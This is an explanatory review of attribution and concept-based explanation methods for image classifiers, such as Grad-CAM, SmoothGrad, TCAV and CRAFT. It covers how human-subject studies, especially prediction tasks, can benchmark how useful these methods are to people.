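# Benchmarking concept-based explanations and attribution methods by their usefulness to people

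## What attribution maps and concept explanations show

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a given output. Much of this work concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The two dominant families of methods for these models are attribution methods and concept-based explanations. An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to one output. For images, the result is an attribution map, also called a saliency map, usually shown as a heatmap over the image. A concept-based explanation describes a model's behaviour through recurring patterns in its internal activations, shown to people as example images or names.

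A benchmark of usefulness compares explanation methods by their effect on people. A participant studies a set of images with the model's answers and some explanations, then tries to predict the model's answers on new images. If the explanations are useful, this person should do better than someone who studied the same images and answers without them. How much a method can help depends on how it turns the model's internal numbers into something a person can look at.

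### From pixels to a class score

Most of these methods began with convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual design. Each layer slides a set of small learned filters over its input and sets negative responses to zero (ReLU). Many layers then keep only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers called activations, which are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The last layers combine the activations into one score per class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score to the probability because lowering the other classes' scores also raises the probability.

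People can recognise some of the content of the activations. Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and looked at which image patches excited each feature map most. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. One fifth-layer map responded to grass in the background, though its patches seemed at first to have nothing in common.

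We can split a classifier *f* into two parts at a chosen layer, so that *f(x) = h(g(x))*. The first part, *g*, maps an image *x* to its activations at that layer, and the second, *h*, maps those activations to the output. Attribution methods trace the output back to positions in the image, while concept-based methods look for patterns in *g(x)*.

### Four ways to draw an attribution map

The oldest recipe of the four uses the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image one can approximate it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Back-propagation, the procedure that also trains the network, delivers all of these derivatives in a single pass.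 For a colour image the map takes the largest magnitude across the colour channels *k*:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class *c* and $I_{ijk}$ is the value of the pixel in row *i* and column *j*. A pixel is bright in the map if a tiny change to its value would change the score a lot. A person sees a dark field with bright specks, which are denser around the object than elsewhere.

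The specks are a nuisance. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, showed one likely cause: when they altered a photograph by an amount no eye could detect, the derivatives at a single pixel swung sharply, although the network's classification stayed correct throughout. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image, compute the gradient map, repeat with fresh noise, and average:

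$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_t), \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and that using more than 50 samples hardly changed the map. The averaged map looks cleaner and follows the object's shape more closely. They judged this by eye, on 200 images, because nobody has a correct map to compare with. They also left open the possibility that the scattered pixels in the raw map are central to the network's decision. Averaging over small perturbations does not directly address a second problem with gradients. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero, because the score has already levelled off and small changes in the feature no longer affect it.

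Grad-CAM gives up pixel resolution and works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, first compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$, then average over the *Z* cells of each map to get one weight per map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

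$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For the networks of the time, the result was a 14-by-14 grid. Software stretches this grid to the size of the photograph, so a person sees a soft coloured blob. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) justifies the loss of detail on the grounds that late feature maps, though coarse, tend to carry more information about the class than single-pixel gradients do. On a picture with a cat and a dog, the blob for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the blob for "boxer" covers the dog. A sharper gradient-based method that Selvaraju and colleagues tried gave nearly the same image for both classes.

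Occlusion measures the importance of an image patch by how much the class's score or probability drops when the patch is covered, so it needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image, ran the classifier again at each position, and recorded how the output changed. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face but not the ball made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The procedure is easy to explain to anyone, but it is slow because the network has to run again for every position of the square.

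All four maps are local explanations, meaning that each explains one prediction on one image. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a whole class or dataset. Simonyan and colleagues produced an early global explanation in the same paper as their saliency map. They started from a blank image and adjusted it until the score for a class, such as a breed of dog, was as high as possible. The result is a synthetic picture of what the network associates with that class.

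A map can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output, whether or not people understand it. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a complete description of the network would be perfectly faithful but unreadable, and they expect a trade-off between faithfulness and readability. When they used occlusion as the reference, Grad-CAM agreed with it better than earlier methods did, but the rank correlation was only 0.254, where 1 means that both methods rank the image patches identically. Two reasonable ways of finding the important regions of an image can evidently disagree a good deal.

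Sometimes knowing which region of an image a model relies on is enough to help people find a bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on further images from the search engine but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers then counted the training images and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90 per cent. The maps marked faces, but people had to infer that gender was the problem, and they already had a fair idea of what might be wrong.

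### Concepts supplied by people, and concepts from clusters

Concept-based methods try to make that step part of the explanation. Most start from the concept activation vector (CAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 along with TCAV, a method that uses it. The user picks a concept, such as stripes, collects images with and without it, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. The CAV is a direction in that layer's activation space that points from the images without the concept towards the images with it. The user can compute it by training a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, or by subtracting the average activation of the images without the concept from the average of those with it.

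TCAV then measures whether the direction matters. It takes the directional derivative of the class score, which is the rate at which the score changes when one nudges the activations slightly along the CAV:

$$\nabla h_c(g(x)) \cdot v$$

Here *v* is the vector for the concept and $h_c$ is the score that the second half of the network computes for class *c*. A positive value means that moving the activations slightly towards "stripes" would raise the score for a class such as "zebra". TCAV adds a statistical check to this measure, and its result concerns a concept in general, whereas a saliency map concerns the pixels of one photograph. However, somebody has to think of the concept beforehand and find pictures of it, so TCAV will miss a network's reliance on anything nobody thought to test. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) also point out in *CRAFT* that the directional derivative inherits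 the noise of gradients, which gets worse the further the chosen layer is from the output.

ACE, which Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues published in 2019, removes the need to guess which concepts to test. It takes the images of one class, cuts them into segments with a standard segmentation algorithm, enlarges each segment to the input size and fills the surroundings with a uniform value. It then runs the segments through the network and clusters the resulting activations. Each cluster is a candidate concept, which a person sees as a group of similar-looking segments, such as wheels or patches of road. ACE discards clusters that look like outliers, such as those whose segments all come from one image, and ranks the rest by their TCAV score.

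Fel and colleagues criticize ACE for four reasons. A segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it contains two patterns. The user has to choose the layer. The clean-up discards an unknown amount of information. The uniform filling is itself a visual feature that was absent from the network's training data, so some of what ACE finds may come from the filling. Their own method, CRAFT, addresses each of these problems.

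### CRAFT step by step

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) first gathers the images that the model assigns to a class, such as "parachute", regardless of their true labels. It includes misclassified images because the aim is to explain the model. Using only correctly classified images would leave out the cases where the model relies on an odd feature.

The second step cuts random rectangular crops from these images and resizes them to the input size. Modern classifiers are trained on many crops, so a crop should resemble their training data more than a segment on a grey background does.

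Next, CRAFT passes all *n* crops through the first half of the network. For a convolutional network, it then averages each feature map over its positions, which leaves one number per map and discards where in the crop the pattern was. The result is a table **A** with *n* rows, one per crop, and *p* columns, one per feature map. None of its entries is negative because of the ReLU.

The central step is to factorise this table. CRAFT looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries whose product comes as close to **A** as possible:

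$$\mathbf{A} \approx \mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf{T}}, \qquad (\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{W}) = \underset{\mathbf{U} \ge 0,\ \mathbf{W} \ge 0}{\arg\min}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\mathbf{A} - \mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}^{\mathsf{T}}\|_F^2$$

The double bars stand for the sum of squared differences over all entries. Each of the *r* columns of **W** is a concept vector, a typical pattern of activation across the *p* feature maps. **U** contains the amount of each concept in each crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts throughout. Because no entry in **U** or **W** can be negative, the method represents each crop as a sum of concepts that can't cancel each other out, which tends to give patterns people can understand.

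In an invented example with three feature maps, the first concept vector is (2, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 1, 3). A crop with coefficients 1.5 and 0.5 then has the activations 1.5 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, 3) = (3, 2, 1.5). Unlike a segment in ACE, the crop belongs to both concepts, in different amounts. To show a concept to a person, CRAFT displays the crops with the highest coefficients for it.

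So far the procedure has used nothing about the output apart from the selection of images. The ranking of concepts brings it in. CRAFT multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered coefficients, and sends them through the second half of the network. It does this many times and asks how much of the variation in the output *Y* comes from each concept. The measure is the total Sobol index, from the statistical field of sensitivity analysis:

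$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

$M_i$ is the random multiplier for concept *i*, and $M_{\sim i}$ is the set of all other multipliers. The index is the variance of the output when only $M_i$ varies, averaged over many settings of the other multipliers and divided by the total variance of the output. It therefore includes effects that a concept has only in combination with another.

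Suppose, in the invented example, that the class score depends only on the third feature map. The first concept contributes nothing to that map, so its index is 0 and the second concept's is 1. Yet the first concept's coefficient in the crop is three times the second's. A pattern's strength in a crop is therefore different from its importance to the output, and CRAFT needs both tables and the second half of the network to distinguish them.

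CRAFT's last step is to locate the concepts in a new image. It keeps **W** fixed and finds the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce the image's activations. It then applies an ordinary attribution method to each concept's coefficient instead of the class score, which gives one heatmap per concept. Some attribution methods need gradients of these coefficients, which are themselves the solution of an optimisation problem. Fel and colleagues compute the gradients from the conditions that hold at the solution, without differentiating through the solver's steps. Because the concept maps are also attribution maps, any weakness of the underlying attribution method carries over to them.

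For the class "chain saw", a study participant can see both a global and a local explanation. The global part shows groups of crops in order of importance, which Fel and colleagues read as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. The local part is a photograph with each concept's region in its own colour. Half of these concepts have nothing to do with chain saws as such. A participant who notices the jeans and the vegetation learns that the model uses more than the saw itself, which an attribution map highlighting the middle of the picture would hardly show.

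CRAFT also has a recursive step, which splits a concept into sub-concepts. Layers near the output tend to merge everything that belongs to a class, so a concept from a late layer may mix several things. In that case, CRAFT takes the tenth of the crops with the highest coefficients and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. To test whether the split helps, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops and asked them to find the one that came from another concept. The 37 laypeople found it in 61 per cent of trials with the original concepts and 67 per cent with sub-concepts. The 36 machine-learning experts found it in 70 and 75 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

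### The astronaut and the shovel

Fel and colleagues open their paper with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. ResNet50, a widely used classifier trained on ImageNet, labels it "shovel", although there is no shovel in the picture. An ordinary heatmap marks the region that mattered for the answer, but a viewer still can't tell why that region led to the label "shovel".

CRAFT illustrates its two most influential concepts for the same prediction with crops from other images in the class. One group shows dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels. The other shows ski pants, like those people wear to clear snow from a driveway. On this reading, the network matched the legs of a spacesuit to winter clothing and the lunar surface to soil, both of which appear with shovels in its training data. These are spurious correlations, because the features predict the label in the training images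 but aren't part of what makes something a shovel.

Researchers describe this difference by saying that attribution shows "where" and concepts show "what". It matters for prediction because a pattern can recur in other photographs, while a highlighted location applies only to one. Someone who accepts the ski-pants explanation can guess how the network will treat a skier standing on bare ground. Someone who sees only the heatmap has to work out the pattern before making that guess. Even Selvaraju and colleagues, who invented Grad-CAM, noted that a coarse highlighted region over a cat leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular.

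The researchers chose the names "dirt" and "ski pants" for groups of crops in this example. CRAFT itself outputs the crops, an importance score and a heatmap. Another viewer might have called the same group "dark trousers" or "legs" and made different predictions as a result. Fel and colleagues concede in their appendix that some concepts are hard to label and that this encourages people to see what they expect.

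### Recognisable concepts and relevant ones

The case for concept explanations rests partly on disappointment with attribution maps. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) reports that attribution methods helped people detect biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. He considers two explanations. The maps may reveal too little, in which case also showing what the model sees should help. Or the models may classify by strategies so unlike human ones that people struggle to follow them, in which case showing those strategies more clearly may not help much. Reasoning alone can't settle the question. In an experiment with participants by Fel and colleagues, the concept-based method CRAFT did better than every attribution method tested in two scenarios and worse than no explanation in the third.

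A more basic reason for testing is that a concept can be recognisable to people but irrelevant to the model. Zeiler and Fergus found a small example in 2013. In a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest response picked out the lettering on the bodywork, but sliding their grey square over the image showed that the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A person who saw only that feature map would have concluded that the network relied on the lettering.

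The importance score guards against such mistakes, but its reliability depends on how accurately importance is estimated. Fel and colleagues found that removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores, which suggests that the Sobol ranking is more faithful. It still ranks only the concepts that the factorisation produced. The factorisation has no unique solution, although results varied little between runs, and it needs a fair number of images of the class. It also returns concepts from any network, even an untrained one. When Fel and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, the concepts CRAFT extracted mostly grouped crops by colour. They count this as a passed check because these concepts differ from those of the trained network, but it also shows that a group of similar crops does not prove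 that a network has learned anything.

Recent methods combine the two families more tightly. Unlike CRAFT, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, starts with words. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill. A segmentation model that accepts text then searches the images for each attribute, and ConEx keeps those that appear in at least 15 per cent of a class's images and cover enough of the object. For each remaining attribute, it computes a concept vector as the difference between the average activations of 100 segments that show the attribute and 100 that show other attributes. It then multiplies a map of where the concept occurs by an ordinary attribution map, so that only regions that score highly on both stay bright. Finally, it blanks out the concept's region, much as Zeiler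 and Fergus covered parts of an image with a grey square, and weights the concept by the share of the class probability that is lost. The full procedure works for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, ConEx so far offers only class-level explanations.

The viewer sees each concept's name and location together, so they don't have to guess its meaning from image crops. However, the vocabulary comes from a language model's description of what a class, such as hornbill, looks like, and such a list is unlikely to include something like the ski pants. A concept that passes the filters is almost guaranteed to be recognisable, but the later, numerical steps determine whether the classifier uses it.

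Elisha and colleagues also ran a study with 58 people. Each participant saw an image with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept from five candidates. They chose correctly in 72 per cent of cases with ConEx, 58 per cent with ACE and 34 per cent with MCD, another automatic concept method. This is good evidence that people can recognise the concepts. However, participants did not have to predict what the classifier would do, and the study did not test any attribution method.

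## Choosing what counts as useful

Participants in the ConEx study were asked to pick the right concept from five candidates. Researchers could also ask people to rate an explanation, predict the classifier's answer to a new image, name the feature the classifier relies on, or decide whether to take its advice. An explanation can score well on one of these tasks and badly on another, so benchmark designers have to decide first what participants must do.

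### Three levels of evaluation

Many researchers start from a scheme in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) that sorts evaluations by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. If a model supports diagnosis, doctors diagnose patients with its help, and the researcher checks whether the explanations lead to better results. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to compare this with how well explanations written by people help with the same task. Application-grounded evaluation is the most direct test and the most expensive, though experts can save time by doing a shorter or partial version of the task.

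A human-grounded evaluation keeps the essence of the task but simplifies it enough for lay people, who are cheaper and easier to find. It suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. A functionally grounded evaluation replaces people with a computed proxy for quality, such as the drop in the class score after removing the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it for methods that are still immature, for experiments that would be unethical with people, and for types of model that studies with people have already validated.

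A simplified task is informative only if it preserves what makes the real task hard, and a computed score only if it tracks results with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim list how to meet these conditions as open problems. They propose a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance as entries, which would show which tasks have similar needs. They suspect that these needs depend on the user's time and expertise, and on whether the user needs a general pattern or the reason for one decision. Each entry in the table would require its own study in a real application.

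*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the benchmark on which Fel and colleagues later tested CRAFT. The benchmark belongs to the human-grounded level because, although its scenarios imitate real uses, its 1,150 participants were online workers who predicted a classifier's answers. A researcher could equally well have chosen several other measures at this level.

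### Ratings of trust and preference

The easiest way to measure usefulness is to ask people what they think. They choose the better of two explanations or rate how much they trust the system. A high rating shows that people like an explanation or believe it, which may affect whether they use it at all, but it doesn't show that they have learned anything. A heatmap that always covered the animal in a photograph would probably look convincing even if the classifier relied on the background. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

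Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people's ratings of explanations indicate how well they can predict a model's answers. The study used 32 undergraduates and two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well an explanation showed the reasons for an answer, then predicted the network's answer to an altered version of the input. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for the reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for the income records.

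Both intervals contain zero but are also consistent with a modest link, which Hase and Bansal say they have not ruled out. Their averages for the income records give mixed evidence of a link. LIME, which lists the features that matter most near one input along with their weights, had the highest rating (5.36) and the largest gain in accuracy, about 11 points. A composite of four explanations had the second-highest rating, which was nearly as high (5.10), but a gain of only 0.3 points.

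### Recognising a concept

Recognition tests check whether the images that represent a concept look alike to people. In CRAFT's intruder test, both laypeople and machine-learning experts found the odd crop in more than 60 per cent of trials, where guessing would succeed in 20 per cent. In a binary-choice test, Fel and colleagues showed participants a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which group suited it better. Experts chose the sub-concept 76 per cent of the time and laypeople 75 per cent. The sub-concepts produced by CRAFT's recursive step therefore look more coherent, although a crop will usually resemble a narrow group more than a broad one.

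Neither test involves the classifier's answers, so a useless explanation could pass both. The colour groups that CRAFT found in a network with random weights would probably pass both, since a green crop is easy to find among four brown ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim do count the intruder test as a form of prediction, but their example is topic models, which sort words into themes, so the groups are the model's own output. With an image classifier, the explanation method makes the groups and the model outputs a class.

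*Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge et al., 2025) reports a "prediction accuracy" that measures how well people recognise concepts, not how well they predict the classifier's output. The study showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted, next to five concepts from the same class, and asked which concept the region belonged to. Participants matched 70 per cent of regions correctly with the paper's own method, HU-MCD, 43 per cent with ACE and 31 per cent with MCD.

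In a study by Grobrügge and colleagues, participants called 50 per cent of MCD's concepts recognisable, compared with 46 per cent of ACE's, but matched fewer of MCD's. The researchers found that MCD's concepts within a class resembled one another, so people could recognise each one and still confuse it with another. In a separate test without participants, they checked whether the concepts mattered to the classifier by deleting concepts from images and recording the classifier's accuracy.

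More recent studies still use such tests. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) had 72 people find intruders and name groups of images, and labelled the naming task "Human Understanding". In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), participants judged whether a sub-concept was an example of its parent concept, and a control group judged names drawn at random, which shows how readily people say yes to anything. For text models, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested the two questions separately, with 42 people finding intruders and rating concepts, and 24 recruited for a prediction test.

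### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is the degree to which someone can predict a model's outputs. Researchers measure it in two ways. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. Success at either suggests that the person understands how the model behaves, at least for the kind of input tested.

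Counterfactual and forward simulation can give different results. Hase and Bansal tested a method that explains an answer by showing the most similar stored example. It raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, but in forward simulation accuracy fell by 2.6 points, a change well within the margin of error. They suggest that these explanations may help only while people can see them next to the input.

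Participants can also score well without understanding the model if the explanation gives away its answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes a heatmap that marks the upper half of the image whenever a model detects a bird and the lower half whenever it doesn't. Anyone who saw this map with the test images could predict every answer without learning anything about how the model detects birds. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) makes the same objection to using raw accuracy to evaluate text explanations. Researchers can prevent the problem by showing participants explanations during training but not during the test.

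People asked to predict a model's answer may also ignore the model and give the true label. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, a participant who can tell a cat from a dog will predict its answers very well. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct and incorrect model answers, so that knowing the true label didn't help.

### Naming features, spotting errors and choosing a model

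A more direct measure is to ask people what the model relies on. If the researcher knows the cause of a bias, a correct answer is good evidence that a person has found it. Colin and colleagues describe a study in which Sixt and colleagues made sure they knew the cause by building the biased features into synthetic images. A useless explanation can still score well if the bias is familiar enough to guess. For example, someone told that a network separates doctors from nurses may suspect gender before seeing a heatmap.

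Spotting errors is closer to what a user needs from day to day. Participants in the HIVE benchmark, for example, had to pick the correct prediction out of four, each shown with its explanation. Success shows that people can tell good answers from bad ones in that setting. But people who know the subject can do this from the image alone, so a study needs another group doing the task without explanations to tell whether the explanations helped.

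Developers often have to choose between models. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes an earlier design in which people saw explanations for two models with similar accuracy, only one of which contained a bug, and picked the model they preferred. Choosing the model without the bug can show that the explanations revealed a relevant difference. But guessing is right half the time, and people may choose the model with the tidier explanations.

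Im and colleagues tested model choice, counterfactual simulation and verbal description in one study, with 43 people who had some experience of machine learning. They trained two networks to detect trains and buses. One had correct training labels, but the other's "positive" images all showed cars, vans or trucks, so it had in effect learned to detect the wrong vehicles. After seeing 32 examples, participants judged which network was more likely to be right on each of 12 images. In the other task, they predicted whether the correctly trained network would change its answer when a large part of the image was blurred.

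Six groups of participants saw SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or artificial "oracle" maps, either only during training or also during the test. A seventh group had no explanations. In the model-choice task, the differences between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated the right answer.

No group did significantly better than the one without maps, which scored 67.8 per cent at choosing models and 56.9 per cent at predicting changes. Even participants who saw the oracle map during the test chose the right model only 75.6 per cent of the time. One person who had seen the oracle map during training thought a network was looking for "long horizontal smears". Oddly, participants who saw SmoothGrad maps only during training scored 80.0 per cent at choosing models, while those who also saw them during the test scored 48.9 per cent. Neither score met the study's corrected threshold for significance,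 though the lower one came close. With about six people in each group, the study could have missed a real benefit.

Explanations helped people describe the models more accurately, as the paper's abstract reports, but only in one task and only with the artificial oracle map. When choosing models, 41.7 per cent of participants with the oracle map mentioned the false alarms on cars and other vehicles, against 16.7 per cent of those without maps and 12.5 per cent of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In the blurring task, the key pattern was that the network didn't change its answer if it had found no train or bus in the original image. Five of the six people without maps described this pattern, but only a third of those with the oracle map and an eighth of those with real maps did so. The maps seem to have distracted people from a simple regularity. Describing a pattern and using it are also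 different skills, since the group that described this one best predicted little better than chance.

### Making better decisions

If an explanation is meant to help people decide, the natural measure is the quality of their decisions. Better decisions show that the combination of person, model and explanation works, but not that anyone understands the model. An explanation can improve decisions simply by persuading people to follow a model whose advice is usually right.

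Buçinca and colleagues compared this measure with prediction. They simulated an AI that judged whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, and made it wrong a quarter of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one online experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In another, people saw the AI's recommendation and judged the food themselves, and 65 of them also saw explanations. Everyone who was given explanations saw both kinds.

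| Task and measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the food: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judging the food: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Judging the food: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
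| Judging the food: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference between the explanations reversed from one task to the other. When they judged the food themselves, they trusted the ingredient list more but were worse at resisting bad advice with it. The prediction task did not reveal this, since accuracy was the same with both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues think the difference lies in effort, because people have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but can skip them and accept its recommendation when making a decision. A small follow-up fits this account. When 11 people judged the food while thinking aloud, which forces some attention, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task.

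The finding is more limited than the paper's title suggests. Overall accuracy at judging the food did not differ between the two explanations, so the disagreement over performance concerns only the cases where the AI was wrong. Participants also saw the explanation with every answer they gave in the prediction task, so the task did not measure what they could apply to new cases without help.

The overall decision scores don't show whether explanations helped people judge the AI's advice or only made them more likely to accept it. People were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its recommendations and 74 per cent with explanations as well, but someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75 per cent. Distinguishing the two effects requires separate figures for right and wrong advice.

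### The argument over prediction

Colin and colleagues chose prediction despite these difficulties. They start from the linear classifier, which people regard as easy to understand because they can work out its answers from its weights. They argue that someone likewise understands a model's rules if applying those rules yields the model's answers. They also draw on the view in psychological research that explanation serves to help people learn and generalise. By that standard, an explanation of one photograph should also help people understand how the model treats others. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) similarly holds that when a language model explains its own answer, the explanation should let a person infer the model's answers to other inputs, and that those inferences should be correct.

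Prediction also tests faithfulness and readability together, because an explanation that lacks either one leads to poor predictions. The measure doesn't depend on whether people like the explanation, whether the classifier is correct, or whether the classifier uses the features a person would. It applies equally to heatmaps, groups of crops and named concepts, which makes it attractive for comparing them.

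One objection is that people can predict outputs without knowing the mechanism. Suppose a classifier answers "boat" whenever it detects water. A participant who believes it detects the colour blue will do just as well if all the water in the test images is blue. Only an image such as a muddy river or a blue car park would expose the mistake. A high score therefore shows that someone has a rule that works on these test images, so the researcher has to choose images for which rival rules give different predictions. A low score may also reflect poor memory rather than a poor explanation, since some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it hard to remember what they had learned by the time of the test.

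The other objection is that some uses need no prediction. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats each use of explanations as a decision problem, with its own definition of success. For an auditor who has to identify the error *e\** behind a model's unwanted behaviour and gives the answer *a*, the definition is:

$$u(a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = e^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

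A developer's success in repairing a model is measured by the repaired model's accuracy on new data, and an auditor's success by whether they find the faulty feature. Neither measure includes the person's ability to predict the original model's answers. An explanation that leads an auditor to the faulty feature has therefore served its purpose, even if the auditor still can't predict most of those answers.

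Prediction is the best single measure for comparing explanation methods when the claim is that they teach people how a model behaves. It is a poor substitute for measuring decisions or repairs when the claim concerns those. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution leads to a different choice for each purpose:

| Purpose | What participants should do | Precaution against a useless explanation |
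|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden bias | Name the feature behind the answers, then predict answers where that feature conflicts with the true class | Include a group without explanations, since people may guess a familiar bias |
| Learn a model's strategy in an expert domain | Predict its answers to new cases | Leave explanations out of the test |
| Understand a model's failures | Predict its answers to new cases, including its mistakes | Use equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers |
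| Know when to rely on a model | Make the real decision with its advice | Score right and wrong advice separately |
| Choose a model to deploy | Pick the better of two models | Use models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data |
| Repair a model | Change the model or its training data | Compare its accuracy on new data with that of a repair made without explanations |
| Check that people can recognise concepts | Find the intruder or match a region to a concept | Add randomly formed groups, and test separately whether the model uses the concepts |
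| Find out whether people would accept an explanation | Rate their trust and preference | Measure performance on the real task as well |

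## Running a prediction study step by step

Colin and colleagues designed their study so that other researchers could repeat it with new explanation methods. They call each participant a "meta-predictor" because the participant predicts the output of a model that itself makes predictions.

The study has three scenarios, each with a classifier that chooses between two classes. One classifier separates huskies from wolves and relies on the background, such as snow or grass. Another identifies leaves, which most people can't do themselves. The third tells kit foxes from red foxes, on images chosen so that it gets half of them wrong.

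Every scenario has eight groups of participants, called conditions. The baseline group sees images and the model's answers but no explanation. The control group also sees a picture that resembles an explanation but carries no information about the model. Each of the other six groups sees maps from one attribution method: the plain gradient map, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion, Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph.

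### From recruitment to the last test image

Colin and colleagues recruited their 1,150 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They prioritized workers with the site's "Master" qualification or a long record of accepted work. Participants received a consent form with the study's purpose, the expected time (5 to 8 minutes) and the payment ($1.40).

All participants began with a practice session, a simplified version of the experiment that taught them to work out a model's rule from attribution maps. To stay in the analysis, they had to correctly predict the model's answers to five test pictures of cats and correctly answer every question in a quiz about the instructions, both at the first attempt. The researchers assigned them to conditions only after the practice session and quiz, so people in the baseline condition had also practised with maps,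 although they saw none in the main experiment.

The main experiment has three sessions. In each, participants study five training images with the model's answers and, depending on their condition, a map for each image. They then see seven new images without maps and predict the model's answer to each. Testing after every five training images shows how quickly people learn, which a single test at the end would not show.

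*ConSim* (2025), a benchmark in which a language model takes the participant's place, uses the same order of learning and testing. Before any individual examples, it adds a phase that describes the task and can present a global explanation of the model being studied.

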